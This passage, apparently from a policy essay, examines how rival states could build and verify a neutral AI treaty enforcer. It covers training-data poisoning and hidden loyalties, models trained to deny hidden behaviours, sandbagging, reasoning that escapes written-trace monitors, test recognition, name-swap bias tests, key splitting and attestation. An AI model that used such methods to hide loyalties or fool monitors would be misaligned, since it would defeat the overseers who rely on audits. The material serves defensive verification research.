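A and B have an advantage here, because they can guess whom a loyalty in their enforcer would favour. Seventeen per cent is also better than it sounds, because an auditor can ask thousands of questions and needs only a few clear answers, and none of the original models gave such an answer. But the loyalty became harder to find when harmless data diluted the poisoned conversations. With 3 per cent of the data poisoned, the fixed tests found nothing even with the politician's name, although the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the conversations meant to trigger it. And if a third country had planted the loyalty, auditors who guessed only A and B would be looking for the wrong name.

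Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate random samples for anything worrying, and it picked out poisoned conversations even when they were rare, though it made more mistakes when they were. But these conversations were easy to recognise because they encouraged political violence. They also made up a share of the training data thousands of times larger than the 250 poisoned documents did in the largest models Souly and colleagues trained. Both results are consistent with *Phantom Transfer*, where the data contained nothing a reader could recognise.

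Future auditors will have to examine models trained to keep a secret. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviours for testing how well auditing methods handle this. The instructions for its training data tell an AI to rewrite any answer that admits to the hidden behaviour, changing the subject if necessary. A denial from such a model would therefore be very weak evidence, although a confession would be strong evidence.

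Watching a model work is also becoming less informative. Developers commonly monitor a model by having another AI read its actions and the reasoning it writes before it answers (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

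One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Deciding that a piece of evidence would hurt A, and giving it a little less weight, is probably easier than solving a 40-minute problem, so an enforcer could do it without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

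An enforcer secretly loyal to A might only need to be slightly worse at noticing A's breaches. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and in December 2025 AISI published the results of an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting it. Auditors for A and B would have to distinguish such a model from one that missed more of A's breaches only because A's data centres were harder to monitor.

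### Training the model together

Neither reading the weights nor testing the model can settle whether it has hidden loyalties, so A and B have good reason to control how it is made. They can train it together and keep a record that lets each of them check every stage.

The parties start by agreeing on the data, the training program and the initial weights. Starting from random weights costs more than adapting a model that one of them already has, but it avoids inheriting whatever that model contains. Each side can strike out any document without giving a reason, and they record where each of the others came from. They then put the documents in order and record a hash of the whole collection, so that neither side can change it unnoticed.

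Next they need random numbers that neither could have doctored. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three solutions: the checker supplies the numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or several parties generate them together. The third suits rivals. In a small example, A secretly picks a digit, say 7, and B picks 5. Each sends the other a hash of its digit combined with a long random string, so that neither can change its choice or guess the other's. They then reveal the digits, add them and keep the last digit of the total, which is 2. If either picked at random, the result is random whatever the other did. If they use much larger numbers, the result can serve as a seed from which a program calculates every random number in the training run.

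The two sides should fix the data before A learns the seed, because otherwise A might choose documents to suit the seed. The last side to reveal its number can also see the result first and might refuse to continue if it dislikes the result, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a breach.

During training, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to continue. Both sides sign the checkpoint's hash. Either side can later load a checkpoint, repeat the next segment of training and compare the result with the following checkpoint. Souly and colleagues used a similar record for their experiment with German. Pythia's developers had published the code, the data and many checkpoints for this family of openly available models, so the team could resume training from the halfway point, after 71,000 steps.

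Their experiment also shows why repeating a few random segments may not be enough. They trained on mixtures of clean and poisoned text for 100 to 300 steps, and some mixtures made the backdoor work almost every time. The full training run had about 142,000 steps. If A and B divided it into 142 segments of 1,000 steps, a saboteur would need to tamper with only one. Repeating 14 random segments would catch the tampering about 10 per cent of the time, and A and B would have to repeat 128 to catch it 90 per cent of the time. The backdoor might fade if the tampering came early, so a saboteur would probably choose one of the last segments. A and B should therefore always repeat those.

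Each side could instead run the entire training at home and compare hashes at every checkpoint. This would double the cost, but A and B may accept that for a model with power over both of them.

The comparison works best if the results match exactly, but rounding can differ between kinds of chip, and small differences can grow over thousands of steps. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed a method in which the trainer calculates with more digits than it needs, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded the close calls, so that the checker can do the same. They used it to repeat training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip. The checker should follow the record only when its own number is also a close call, or the trainer could use the record as another way to tamper.

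The larger of the two models they tested, a version of GPT-2, had 117 million weights. An enforcer might need thousands of times as many, spread over thousands of chips. If A and B could not get an exact match, they would have to accept small differences, and a saboteur might hide a change among them, much as Choudhary and colleagues hid theirs under noise. Using the same type of chip on both sides would make an exact match easier to get, but a flaw in that chip would then affect both runs.

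Another check takes less computation and relies on a model being briefly better at predicting text it has just been trained on. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud used this effect in a "proof of training data", a procedure by which a trainer convinces someone else that certain data produced a model. The checker tests each checkpoint on the documents that the trainer says it has just used. If the model does no better on them than on other documents, the trainer probably left them out. The procedure caught every attack known from earlier schemes of this kind. But it mainly confirms that the trainer used the declared documents, and it might miss a few hundred undeclared ones mixed in with them.

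| Way of corrupting the enforcer | Would joint training prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Doctoring the random numbers | Yes, if at least one side drew its share honestly |
| Changing the weights after training | Yes, because the hash would no longer match |
| Using undeclared data during training | Yes, if both sides repeat every step exactly, but a sample of segments may miss it |
| Hiding poisoned documents in the agreed data | No |
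| Using data from a model with a hidden bias | No |
| Corrupting a compiler or chip that both sides use | No |

Joint training therefore protects well against a partner who departs from the agreed procedure, but does little against backdoors or unwanted aims that the procedure itself lets in. A third country could have planted a backdoor by putting 250 documents on public websites years before A and B collected their data. Both states would approve the documents, their hashes would match, and so would every repeated segment of training, because both would be training the same backdoor into the model. The model could also learn an aim that nobody planted, such as pleasing whoever grades its verdicts, and repeating the training exactly would reproduce that aim too.

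A and B could look for such a flaw by training a second model on data they had collected separately and comparing the two models' verdicts. If both collections came mostly from the public web, the same 250 documents might be in each, so each state could contribute material that had never been online, such as its own inspection records.

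## Agreeing on the rules and testing for neutrality

Joint training gives A and B a model whose history they both know, but they still have to specify what it should enforce. The enforcer could then fail to follow the specification, for instance by letting a run above the cap continue. It could also follow the specification exactly and do something neither state wanted, because the specification is wrong. More training might fix the first problem, but only the parties can fix the second, by deciding what they meant. That becomes much harder once a dispute has begun and each state knows which interpretation would help it.

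### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund with no manager. It ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments in a currency called ether. The network runs smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. The DAO's members voted on which projects to fund, and its smart contract held and paid out the money. A website explained the rules in English, but Bitcoin Magazine noted that the fund's terms placed the agreement in the code. The English explanation could add nothing to what the code promised.

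A function called "split" let members of The DAO move their share into a new fund. The code paid out the share before updating the member's balance (Fortune, 2026). On 17 June 2016 an attacker called the function repeatedly, each time before the previous call had finished. Someone with a share of 100 ether could collect 100 on every call, because the balance had not yet been reduced. Within hours the attacker had taken a third of The DAO's holdings, 3.6 million ether, which WithSecure (2016) valued at about $53 million. The developers had known about this type of flaw for five days, but one of them had published a post arguing that The DAO was safe.

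Matching hashes and double-compiling would not have revealed the flaw, because the network was running the program that the developers had written. A formal proof could have revealed it, but only if somebody had thought to specify that no member may withdraw more than their share.

The members had meant the fund to invest their money, and most of them regarded the withdrawal as theft. But Wall (2016) pointed out in *Notes from the Vault* that if the code was the agreement, the attacker had not broken it. Someone claiming to represent the attacker reportedly offered to return part of the money if the attacker could keep the rest, and the community refused. *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016), a notice that Ethereum's creator posted on the day of the attack, said the attacker could not withdraw the ether from the new fund for about 27 days, which gave the community some time to decide.

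On 20 July most of the community adopted a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's rules that moved the money into a new account for the original investors. Some members refused the change and kept the old record going as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still held coins worth around $7 million that September. Critics complained that influential supporters of the fork had put their own money into The DAO (Fortune, 2016).

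Wall, who works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, argues that ordinary contracts handle such trouble better because the people who write them expect gaps. Lenders, for example, often include terms that let them demand immediate repayment if a borrower's finances worsen, but when a borrower breaches those terms, they usually renegotiate. The parties to a contract also usually choose a court with no stake in the outcome, whereas the people who voted on The DAO could vote for their own commercial interests.

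A and B could copy both habits. For some breaches, the enforcer could call the two governments to a meeting before cutting any power. The agreement could also name the people who will settle cases where its text and purpose conflict, so that neither state can claim, as The DAO's attacker could, that whatever the machine permits is lawful.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A model that understands ordinary language might avoid some of these gaps by considering a rule's purpose. The Institute for Law and AI's *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before accepting a task, such an agent would identify the provisions the task might breach and the plausible readings of each. If the text was ambiguous, the agent would consult related law and the rulings of the treaty's tribunal.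 It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that chance was higher than the parties had agreed to accept.

The parties would need to set the limit carefully. If a state's agents took 1,000 actions a year, each with a 4 per cent chance of being a breach, they would commit about 40 breaches a year without ever exceeding a 5 per cent limit.

The treaty would be part of the agents' specification, so they would not need to respect the law or fear punishment to comply. An agent might still argue that treaties bind only states, so the parties would write into the treaty that it covers their agents and that each state is responsible for what its agents do.

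By default, the agents would interpret the treaty by the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties and how they have applied the treaty. If the meaning is still unclear, or the result is absurd, the interpreter may turn to the records of the negotiations.

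These rules do not settle every case. If a treaty covered only "specialised AI chips", the ordinary meaning would probably leave out a warehouse full of consumer graphics cards, but the treaty's purpose would bring it in. The parties could reduce such doubts by agreeing on special definitions, and could set up a human tribunal to settle the rest. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before real ones came up, which would give the agents precedents to follow. However, its rulings might gradually depart from what the states intended, and a state that disliked them might withdraw.

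A government could also flood the internet with false accounts of how states have applied a treaty, hoping that the agents would treat them as precedent. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could consult only an authenticated record.

The proposal in *Treaty-Following AI* differs from a joint enforcer mainly in that each state would keep its own agents. When a provision has several defensible readings, a neutral judge looks for the best one, while a government's lawyer looks for one that suits the government. The paper considers it unlikely that states would use agents that ignored their interests entirely, and accepts that two states' agents might therefore apply the same treaty differently. A joint enforcer can't read the treaty as a government's lawyer would, because any reading it chose to please A would be a ruling against B.

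The agents would have an advantage over a joint enforcer because an agent ordered to start a forbidden run knows about it directly, while an enforcer has to infer it from power readings. But A would have to verify that B's agents followed the treaty and that B had no other agents, and each side's agents would do nothing about a breach by the other side. A and B could use both systems, with the enforcer handling any breaches the agents didn't prevent.

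### The same rule in different words

Both systems depend on a model applying a rule the same way each time. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this with 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a policy covers "car accessories", and an accident damages a satellite navigation device in the car. The question is whether ordinary speakers of English would call the device an accessory.

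The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways. They asked whether the policy covered the loss, giving the choices as "yes or no" or "no or yes". They asked whether the model agreed that the policy covered it, or disagreed that it did not. They also offered the two answers as options A and B, in either order. The nine questions all had the same correct answer, but the models answered all nine consistently in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 did best, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine questions in 68 disputes and to all nine in five.

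Some of the questions contained double negatives, which confuse people too. But even without the four questions that most often produced an odd answer, the models were fully consistent in only a third of cases. The study deliberately used models with little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. But they show why a party to a dispute should not be able to choose the question's wording, since the party could try different wordings until one produced the answer it wanted.

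More recent evidence suggests the problem persists. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models that judge other models' output. It used 880 items, each with two sets of instructions that differed only in wording. Rewording made verdicts less consistent on all four tasks, and on two the effect was large enough to matter in practice. Within one family of models, larger models were not reliably more stable. None of the tasks involved legal texts.

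*JudgeSense* also separated the effect of wording from randomness by checking how often a judge agreed with itself when it saw the same instructions twice. If an enforcer gives the same verdict 98 per cent of the time on identical files and 95 per cent on reworded ones, the rewording accounts for three percentage points of the inconsistency. If the figures were 90 and 89 per cent, the effect of wording would look smaller, but the enforcer would be less reliable. *JudgeSense* found a similar pattern when it ran one judge inside the software that lets a model act as an agent, which is how an enforcer would probably run. A and B should therefore measure both kinds of inconsistency in the complete system they intend to install.

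*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports more encouraging results from asking models whether people in short stories had violated a rule. Changes to the instructions and the answer scale shifted the models' judgements, but the rule's wording and purpose still influenced them reliably, much as they influence people's. A model can therefore be somewhat erratic and still understand what a rule is for.

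An AI enforcer's explanations may be less reliable than its answers. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law and gave plausible answers, but had not used that method. They had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups, instead of looking at what states had done and said. A and B would do better to compare the enforcer's verdicts across many similar cases than to rely on the reasons it gives.

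The two states could also limit the damage by requiring every case to reach the enforcer in one fixed form that neither controls. The enforcer could then judge five wordings of each case and refer the case to a human panel unless all five verdicts matched.

### National slant

An enforcer could be perfectly consistent and still favour one side. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). In one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals,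 Warn Researchers*). CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions. The model matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*).

China would not accept these results as a test of neutrality. The tester belongs to a rival government, whose commerce secretary announced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates". The questions also tested for only one government's narratives, so a model that repeated every American talking point could have scored perfectly.

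*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), since updated with newer models, uses a fairer design. The team, led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, asked models how far they agreed with statements on seven disputed subjects and with the reverse of each statement. One statement was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and its reverse was that the commitment would do more to undermine stability. A model that agrees with both has a tendency to agree rather than a position on Taiwan, so its two answers cancel out. The model from the French company Mistral agreed most readily but was neutral overall.

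The team asked each question 64 times in each language and scored the 19,712 answers from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). The five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and all leaned towards China. The five American models averaged +0.12, with some on each side of zero. The gap between the two groups was 1.5 points on Taiwan but only 0.14 on the role of the dollar. An enforcer that compared power readings with a cap would probably be less exposed to this slant than one that judged whether a government had acted in good faith.

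Language mattered about as much as nationality. All 11 models, including the American ones, leaned an average of 0.84 points further towards China when the team asked in Mandarin. Asking in Portuguese moved them by only 0.12 points, so the shift was mostly specific to Mandarin. Treaties often have an official text in each party's language, so this could easily affect A and B. If A submits its explanations in English and B in Mandarin, an enforcer might favour each state in its own language or favour one of them in both. The enforcer could judge every case in both languages, using translations that both states had approved.

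Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, came closer to testing how a model would judge a dispute. They gave four models a neutral description of a historical event and two countries' views of it, then asked which view was correct. The models could also answer that both views were wrong or equally correct. For the United States and China, the team used 14 events and asked about each three times. They then repeated the questions with a country's name on each view, and once more with the names swapped.

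| Model (developer's country) | Chose the US view | Chose the Chinese view | Called both wrong | Called both wrong after the names were swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 5% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 10% | 67% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 0% | 14% |

The Russian model chose the American view almost as often as GPT-4o-mini did, so a developer's nationality does not always predict a model's slant. Asking the models to be unbiased made little difference. Telling them to answer as a Chinese patriot made all four choose the Chinese view at least 93 per cent of the time, which suggests that whoever writes an enforcer's instructions could change its slant more easily than whoever trains it.

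These percentages are rough because each model gave only 42 answers. The swapped version also has a flaw, because a model that knows the history has good reason to call both views wrong when a question attributes America's well-known view of an event to China. For a fair test, A and B would need to swap only cases in which either party could plausibly have done what the case describes.

### The name-swap test

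A and B can build an acceptance test on this idea. Each state secretly writes several thousand invented cases, each with power readings, network records and an explanation from the accused state. They record the hash of the enforcer's weights and exchange hashes of their cases, so neither state can then adjust the model to suit the other's cases or rewrite its own cases after seeing the results. They run every case twice, once with A as the accused and once with B. Place names, company names and languages change too.

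The two states need to agree only that the verdict should not depend on the name of the accused. They do not have to agree on the right verdict in any of these cases, which makes this test much easier for rivals to accept than one with an answer key.

Suppose they run 2,000 cases and the two verdicts match in 1,940 of them. In the other 60, the enforcer convicts only B 42 times and only A 18 times. If the names made no difference, each of these 60 cases would be equally likely to go against A or B, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than three times in 1,000. B's conviction rate is 1.2 percentage points higher than A's. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 0.4 and 2 points.

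A and B have to publish in advance how large a gap they would count as bias, because after the test each would favour the limit that suited it. The safer rule is to pass the enforcer only if the whole range of likely gaps lies within one percentage point of zero. Approving any enforcer for which the test found no statistically significant bias would be a mistake, because a test with 50 cases would hardly ever find any, and a state that expected to benefit from a bias could argue for a short test. With 2,000 cases, even a perfectly fair enforcer as erratic as this one would fail about half the time. With 10,000 cases it would almost always pass, and an enforcer with a true gap of 1.2 points would almost always fail.

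The parties also need a separate limit for each important type of case. An enforcer might be harsher on B in cases about hidden chips and harsher on A in cases about late reports, and the two biases could cancel out in the total.

| Fault in the enforcer | Does the name-swap test find it? |
|---|---|
| Convicts more readily when the accused is B | Yes, with enough cases |
| Believes explanations in one language more readily | Only if the test swaps the languages too |
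| Treats B's ordinary working habits as suspicious | No |
| Acquits everyone | No |
| Is fair until a real crisis | No |

An enforcer trained mostly on A's records might be biased against B's habits. The test would miss this bias because changing the names leaves those habits in the readings, so the two verdicts would match. To find it, A and B would have to run the enforcer on real lawful jobs from both countries and compare the false alarm rates.

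An enforcer that never convicts anyone passes the name-swap test, because it treats both states alike. A and B therefore also need test cases whose correct answers they have agreed on, including staged breaches in their own data centres.

Behaviour that appears only in a real crisis is much harder to find. If the enforcer showed no bias in 10,000 invented crises, A and B could be 95 per cent confident that it would show bias in fewer than about three in 10,000 crises of the same kind. But this holds only if the enforcer cannot tell the invented crises from a real one. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that models sometimes change their behaviour when they recognise a test. A real crisis would come with months of consistent records from thousands of devices, which would be difficult to invent without a mistake.

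The testers could make it harder for the enforcer to tell a test from real use by giving an isolated copy the real records up to a certain day and adding an invented breach after that. They could also replace the keys it uses to check signatures, so that the invented readings appeared genuine. Even then, a concealed trigger could depend on something the testers had no reason to include. Passing the name-swap test is therefore good evidence against an ordinary slant picked up in training, but weak evidence against deliberate sabotage.

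### Equal rules for unequal parties

An enforcer could pass all these tests and still give B grounds to call it unfair. Suppose the penalty for a serious breach is to shut one data centre for a month. If A has 200 data centres of equal size and B has 10, A loses 0.5 per cent of its computing power and B loses 10 per cent. Or suppose the enforcer inspects any building that draws more than 50 megawatts. If A's newer chips do twice as much work per watt, the enforcer will inspect B's buildings at half the computing power of A's. In each example the enforcer applies the same rule to both states, so swapping their names would reveal no bias.

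Even equal accuracy can produce unequal results. Suppose the enforcer catches 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful jobs, whichever state runs them. States A and B each run 10,000 jobs, and 100 of A's and 10 of B's are breaches.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches caught | 90 | 9 |
| Lawful jobs wrongly flagged | 99 | 100 |
| Share of accusations that are correct | 48% | 8% |

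B can complain that more than nine in ten accusations against it are false, compared with about half of those against A. The enforcer could correct this by demanding stronger evidence before accusing B. But A would then object that it could be convicted on evidence that would clear B, and the name-swap test would show a bias. As long as the two states breach the rules at different rates, an enforcer that makes mistakes cannot both apply one standard of evidence and make its accusations equally trustworthy, except by coincidence, so A and B have to choose which kind of equality they want.

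The two states must therefore negotiate their definition of neutrality, because engineers cannot settle it for them. They might choose identical rules, equal burdens, equal false-alarm rates or some mixture of these. B might accept identical caps in return for penalties proportional to each state's computing power. A might accept more inspections than B because A has more to hide.

*Treaty-Following AI* points out that treaties can openly impose different duties on different parties, and that AI systems could apply much longer and more detailed texts than people usually negotiate, with separate obligations for individual sites. One possible bargain is for the leading state to share the benefits of its AI in return for the weaker state's restraint. The weaker state might reasonably fear that the leader will stop sharing once the gap between them has grown, which is Fearon's commitment problem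 again. An enforcer would help only if it could also make the leader share what it had promised.

More detailed rules, however, take longer to negotiate and contain more provisions that might conflict. A state with few experts could also agree to an unequal rule without noticing, such as a power limit that looked the same for everyone but favored the other side's chips. Before signing, each state could apply the draft rules to a year of its own records and count the inspections, false alarms and shutdowns they would have caused.

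Unequal rules also change the acceptance test. If the treaty lets A train with twice as much computation as B, a run that is lawful for A may be a breach for B, and a faithful enforcer will give different verdicts when testers swap only the names. The testers have to swap each state's allowances and duties along with its name. An enforcer that passes this test applies the treaty faithfully, even if the treaty favours A.

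## Keeping control after installation

The acceptance tests apply to only one version of the enforcer. If A could later load different weights or rewrite the rules on its own, B's tests would not cover the version in use. The two states can prevent this by making the enforcer's machines refuse any update without a valid digital signature, but whoever controls the signing key would then control the enforcer.

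A and B could require both states' signatures on every update, as Simmons did for seismic records. But a single thief could steal A's key, or a single fire could destroy it. Splitting the key among several people helps with both problems.

### Splitting a key

The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three officials should be able to recover it. The person splitting the key picks a random slope, say 3, to get the line y = 7 + 3x. The officials receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. Any two of them can together draw the line and find the key, 7, where the line crosses the vertical axis.

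The heights are 10, 13 and 16, but each share is only the remainder after dividing the height by a prime number. With 11 as the prime, the shares are 10, 2 and 5. The first and third officials subtract 10 from 5 and get −5, which counts as 6 because the method treats numbers that differ by 11 as equal. The line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3 and the key is 10 − 3, or 7. The first official alone knows only that the height at x = 1 is 10. Every key from 0 to 10 fits that share with exactly one slope, so the official can only guess. Replacing the line with a curve that has more bends raises the number of officials needed to recover the key.

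A higher threshold makes a key harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose seven people hold shares, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when needed.

| Holders needed | Chance that corrupt holders can use the key | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | almost 0 |
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
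| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | almost 0 | 52% |

These figures apply only if the holders are independent of each other. If three of the seven work for A's government, a threshold of three lets A use the key whenever it likes.

### Shares without a trusted dealer

In Shamir's method, somebody has to choose the key and hand out the shares, and that person knows the key. Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991), in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, called such arrangements autocratic and pointed out that in international dealings there is often nobody all the participants trust.

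They started from a known way to lock a vault so that two people must open it together. To set the lock, each person secretly enters a random number. The lock adds the numbers digit by digit, dropping any tens, to get the combination. If A enters 3815 and B enters 9460, the combination is 2275. Neither person knows it, and either one alone has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the vault on the first try.

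Ingemarsson and Simmons extended this to cases where only some of the participants should be needed. Suppose A, B and a neutral state C want any two of them to be able to act. Each picks a secret digit, splits it into two random parts that add up to it (again dropping any tens), and gives one part to each of the others.

| State | Its own digit | Part from A | Part from B | Part from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
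| A | 4 | | 1 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 9 | | 5 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 6 | |

The key is 9, the last digit of 4 + 7 + 8 = 19. A and B can find it without C because between them they hold both parts of C's digit, 3 and 5, which add up to 8. A alone lacks one part of B's digit and one part of C's, so to A all ten possible keys remain equally likely.

A participant can also divide its number among people it chooses. A might divide its number among three of its officials so that any two can act for it, and B might do the same. If each of B's officials had a 10 per cent chance of taking a bribe, A would have only a 2.8 per cent chance of getting B's number. Either side could also lose one share and still act.

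The protocol stops any participant from gaining more power than the others agreed to, but it does not stop sabotage, as Ingemarsson and Simmons acknowledged. C could hand out false parts, and A and B might not discover this until they tried to open the vault without C. Pedersen's *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party* describes a scheme in which the members choose a key together and share it in a way that each can verify. Schemes without a trusted dealer still require other assumptions, such as the one in *Mutually Trusted Authority-Free Secret Sharing Schemes* that the participants can communicate securely.

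B might also read the key if a device in its data centre assembles it from the shares. Some newer methods avoid this by having each holder calculate part of a signature from its own share, so the whole key never exists in one place.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its operators have signed the top level, the root zone, since 2010, according to CircleID (2026). All these signatures depend on one key, which its keepers use only at planned ceremonies.

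IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to take part before the hardware holding the key will work. The officers come from separate organisations with no ties to the companies that run the root zone. They cannot use the key without the operator, because the hardware stays in the operator's secure facilities. A separate key protects the backups, and recovering it takes five of seven shares. Each holder must prove every year that they still have their share. If a backup goes out of sight on its way to another facility, the operator must treat the key on it as compromised and may not put it into use.

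IANA publishes the PIN for the officers' smartcards, 11223344, presumably because the protection comes from keeping the cards apart. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* provides access to scripts, audit logs and photographs of the ceremonies, so outsiders can check whether the officers followed the procedure. A and B would also want other countries to be able to check their procedure.

Replacing the key has been slow. The policy assumes that a key will serve for about five years. Confusing measurements delayed the first replacement from October 2017 to 2018. Slides from the Finnish network operators' group NOG.FI describe the delays to the second. Preparations began in 2020, but the keyholders could not travel during the pandemic. The operator generated a new key in 2023, abandoned it because the hardware was reaching the end of its life, and made another in 2024. The switch took place on 11 October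 2026, with some reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The operator plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

A and B would face a worse version of this problem. Their officials might be unable or unwilling to meet in a crisis, when an urgent repair to the enforcer would matter most.

### Ethereum's setup

In 2023 the Ethereum network needed a set of public numbers calculated from a secret number that nobody must know. Anyone who knew it could forge certain proofs about the network's data, so the Ethereum Foundation (2023) invited the public to create the secret together. Each contributor mixed their own random secret into a disguised version of the number and passed the result on. Recovering the number would require every contributor's secret, so it is safe if at least one person kept theirs hidden.

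The ceremony ran for 208 days and collected 141,416 contributions, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2024). Many came from people or groups who each controlled several accounts. This did no damage, because extra contributions from a dishonest person cannot undo an honest one.

A flaw that made everyone's random numbers predictable would have been more serious. Contributors could reduce this risk by using separately written programs. The 14 special contributions drew randomness from sources including a satellite, a marble machine and a chemical explosion. Some contributors worked on isolated computers and destroyed the hardware afterwards.

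The rules "one honest participant is enough" and "three of seven" serve different purposes. Nobody needs Ethereum's secret again, so the best thing its contributors could do was forget their parts. The root key, however, has to sign again every few months. A and B could use Ethereum's approach for something they need only once, such as the random seed for training. An update key must remain usable, so they have to choose how many people together can use it and how many can block its use.

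### Attestation and sealed chips

The update key determines which updates a machine will accept if nobody has tampered with it. B also needs to know that this is still true of the machines in A's data centres. For this it can use attestation, in which a chip signs a report stating which software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip hashes each piece of software as the machine starts. To request a report, B sends a random number. The chip uses its key to sign this number together with the hashes, so A cannot pass off an old report as new.

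Using a secure chip is better than relying on a hash from an ordinary computer, which A could fake, but B still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that the chip's key is secret. Researchers have defeated current secure chips when they had physical access, as A does.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody has opened it, for instance with a seal that nobody can copy exactly. B learns of a break-in only at its next inspection, so if it inspects monthly, A could go undetected for almost a month. An enclosure that wipes the chip's keys as soon as it detects tampering, like the one around Brotz's treaty sensor, responds faster, but a false alarm could disable an expensive machine.

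In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed combining these protections in what they called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. An additional processor would monitor how an AI chip was used and enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the computation in a training run. A secure enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering. The chip could prove that it had followed a rule without revealing what it had calculated, much as an information barrier hides a warhead's design.

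The design would be open source, so A and B could both study it. They would still have to check that the factory had followed the design, and comparing a modern chip with its layout is difficult. Chips made before the scheme began would need separate monitoring. The design is "flexible" in that the rules on the chip could change after installation. This lets the parties repair a bad rule, but it also lets whoever signs the updates change what millions of chips will allow.

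### When the mathematics fails

Signed updates, attestation and signed sensor readings are trustworthy only if nobody can forge a signature. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

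The companies have not named the vulnerable algorithms or published their methods. They are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now. Three days earlier, America's National Security Agency had also urged operators of sensitive government systems to hurry, warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

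That warning applies to a joint enforcer because some of its keys would have to last as long as its hardware. A manufacturer might build the chip's attestation key and the key that checks updates permanently into the circuits. If the signature method later failed, A and B might have to replace every chip.

A secret discovery would be more dangerous than a public one. If A learned how to forge signatures and B did not know, A could approve an update in B's name, and the rule that both must consent would no longer protect B. Splitting B's key among a hundred officials would not help, because A could forge the signature without the key. The splitting itself would still be sound, since someone who lacked a share could only guess the key, however powerful their computers were.

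A broken signature method would also make old evidence unreliable. If the method failed in 2030, A could forge a power reading dated 2027, and B could dismiss a genuine one as forged. A and B should therefore sign their archive again with a new method while the old one is still secure. They could also require every update to carry signatures from two mathematically unrelated methods, so that a forger would have to break both.

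The parties would also need a way to replace the method for checking updates if it failed. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to switch encryption algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single one. But a party that can replace the method for checking updates can then approve any other change it wants.

### Who may change the enforcer

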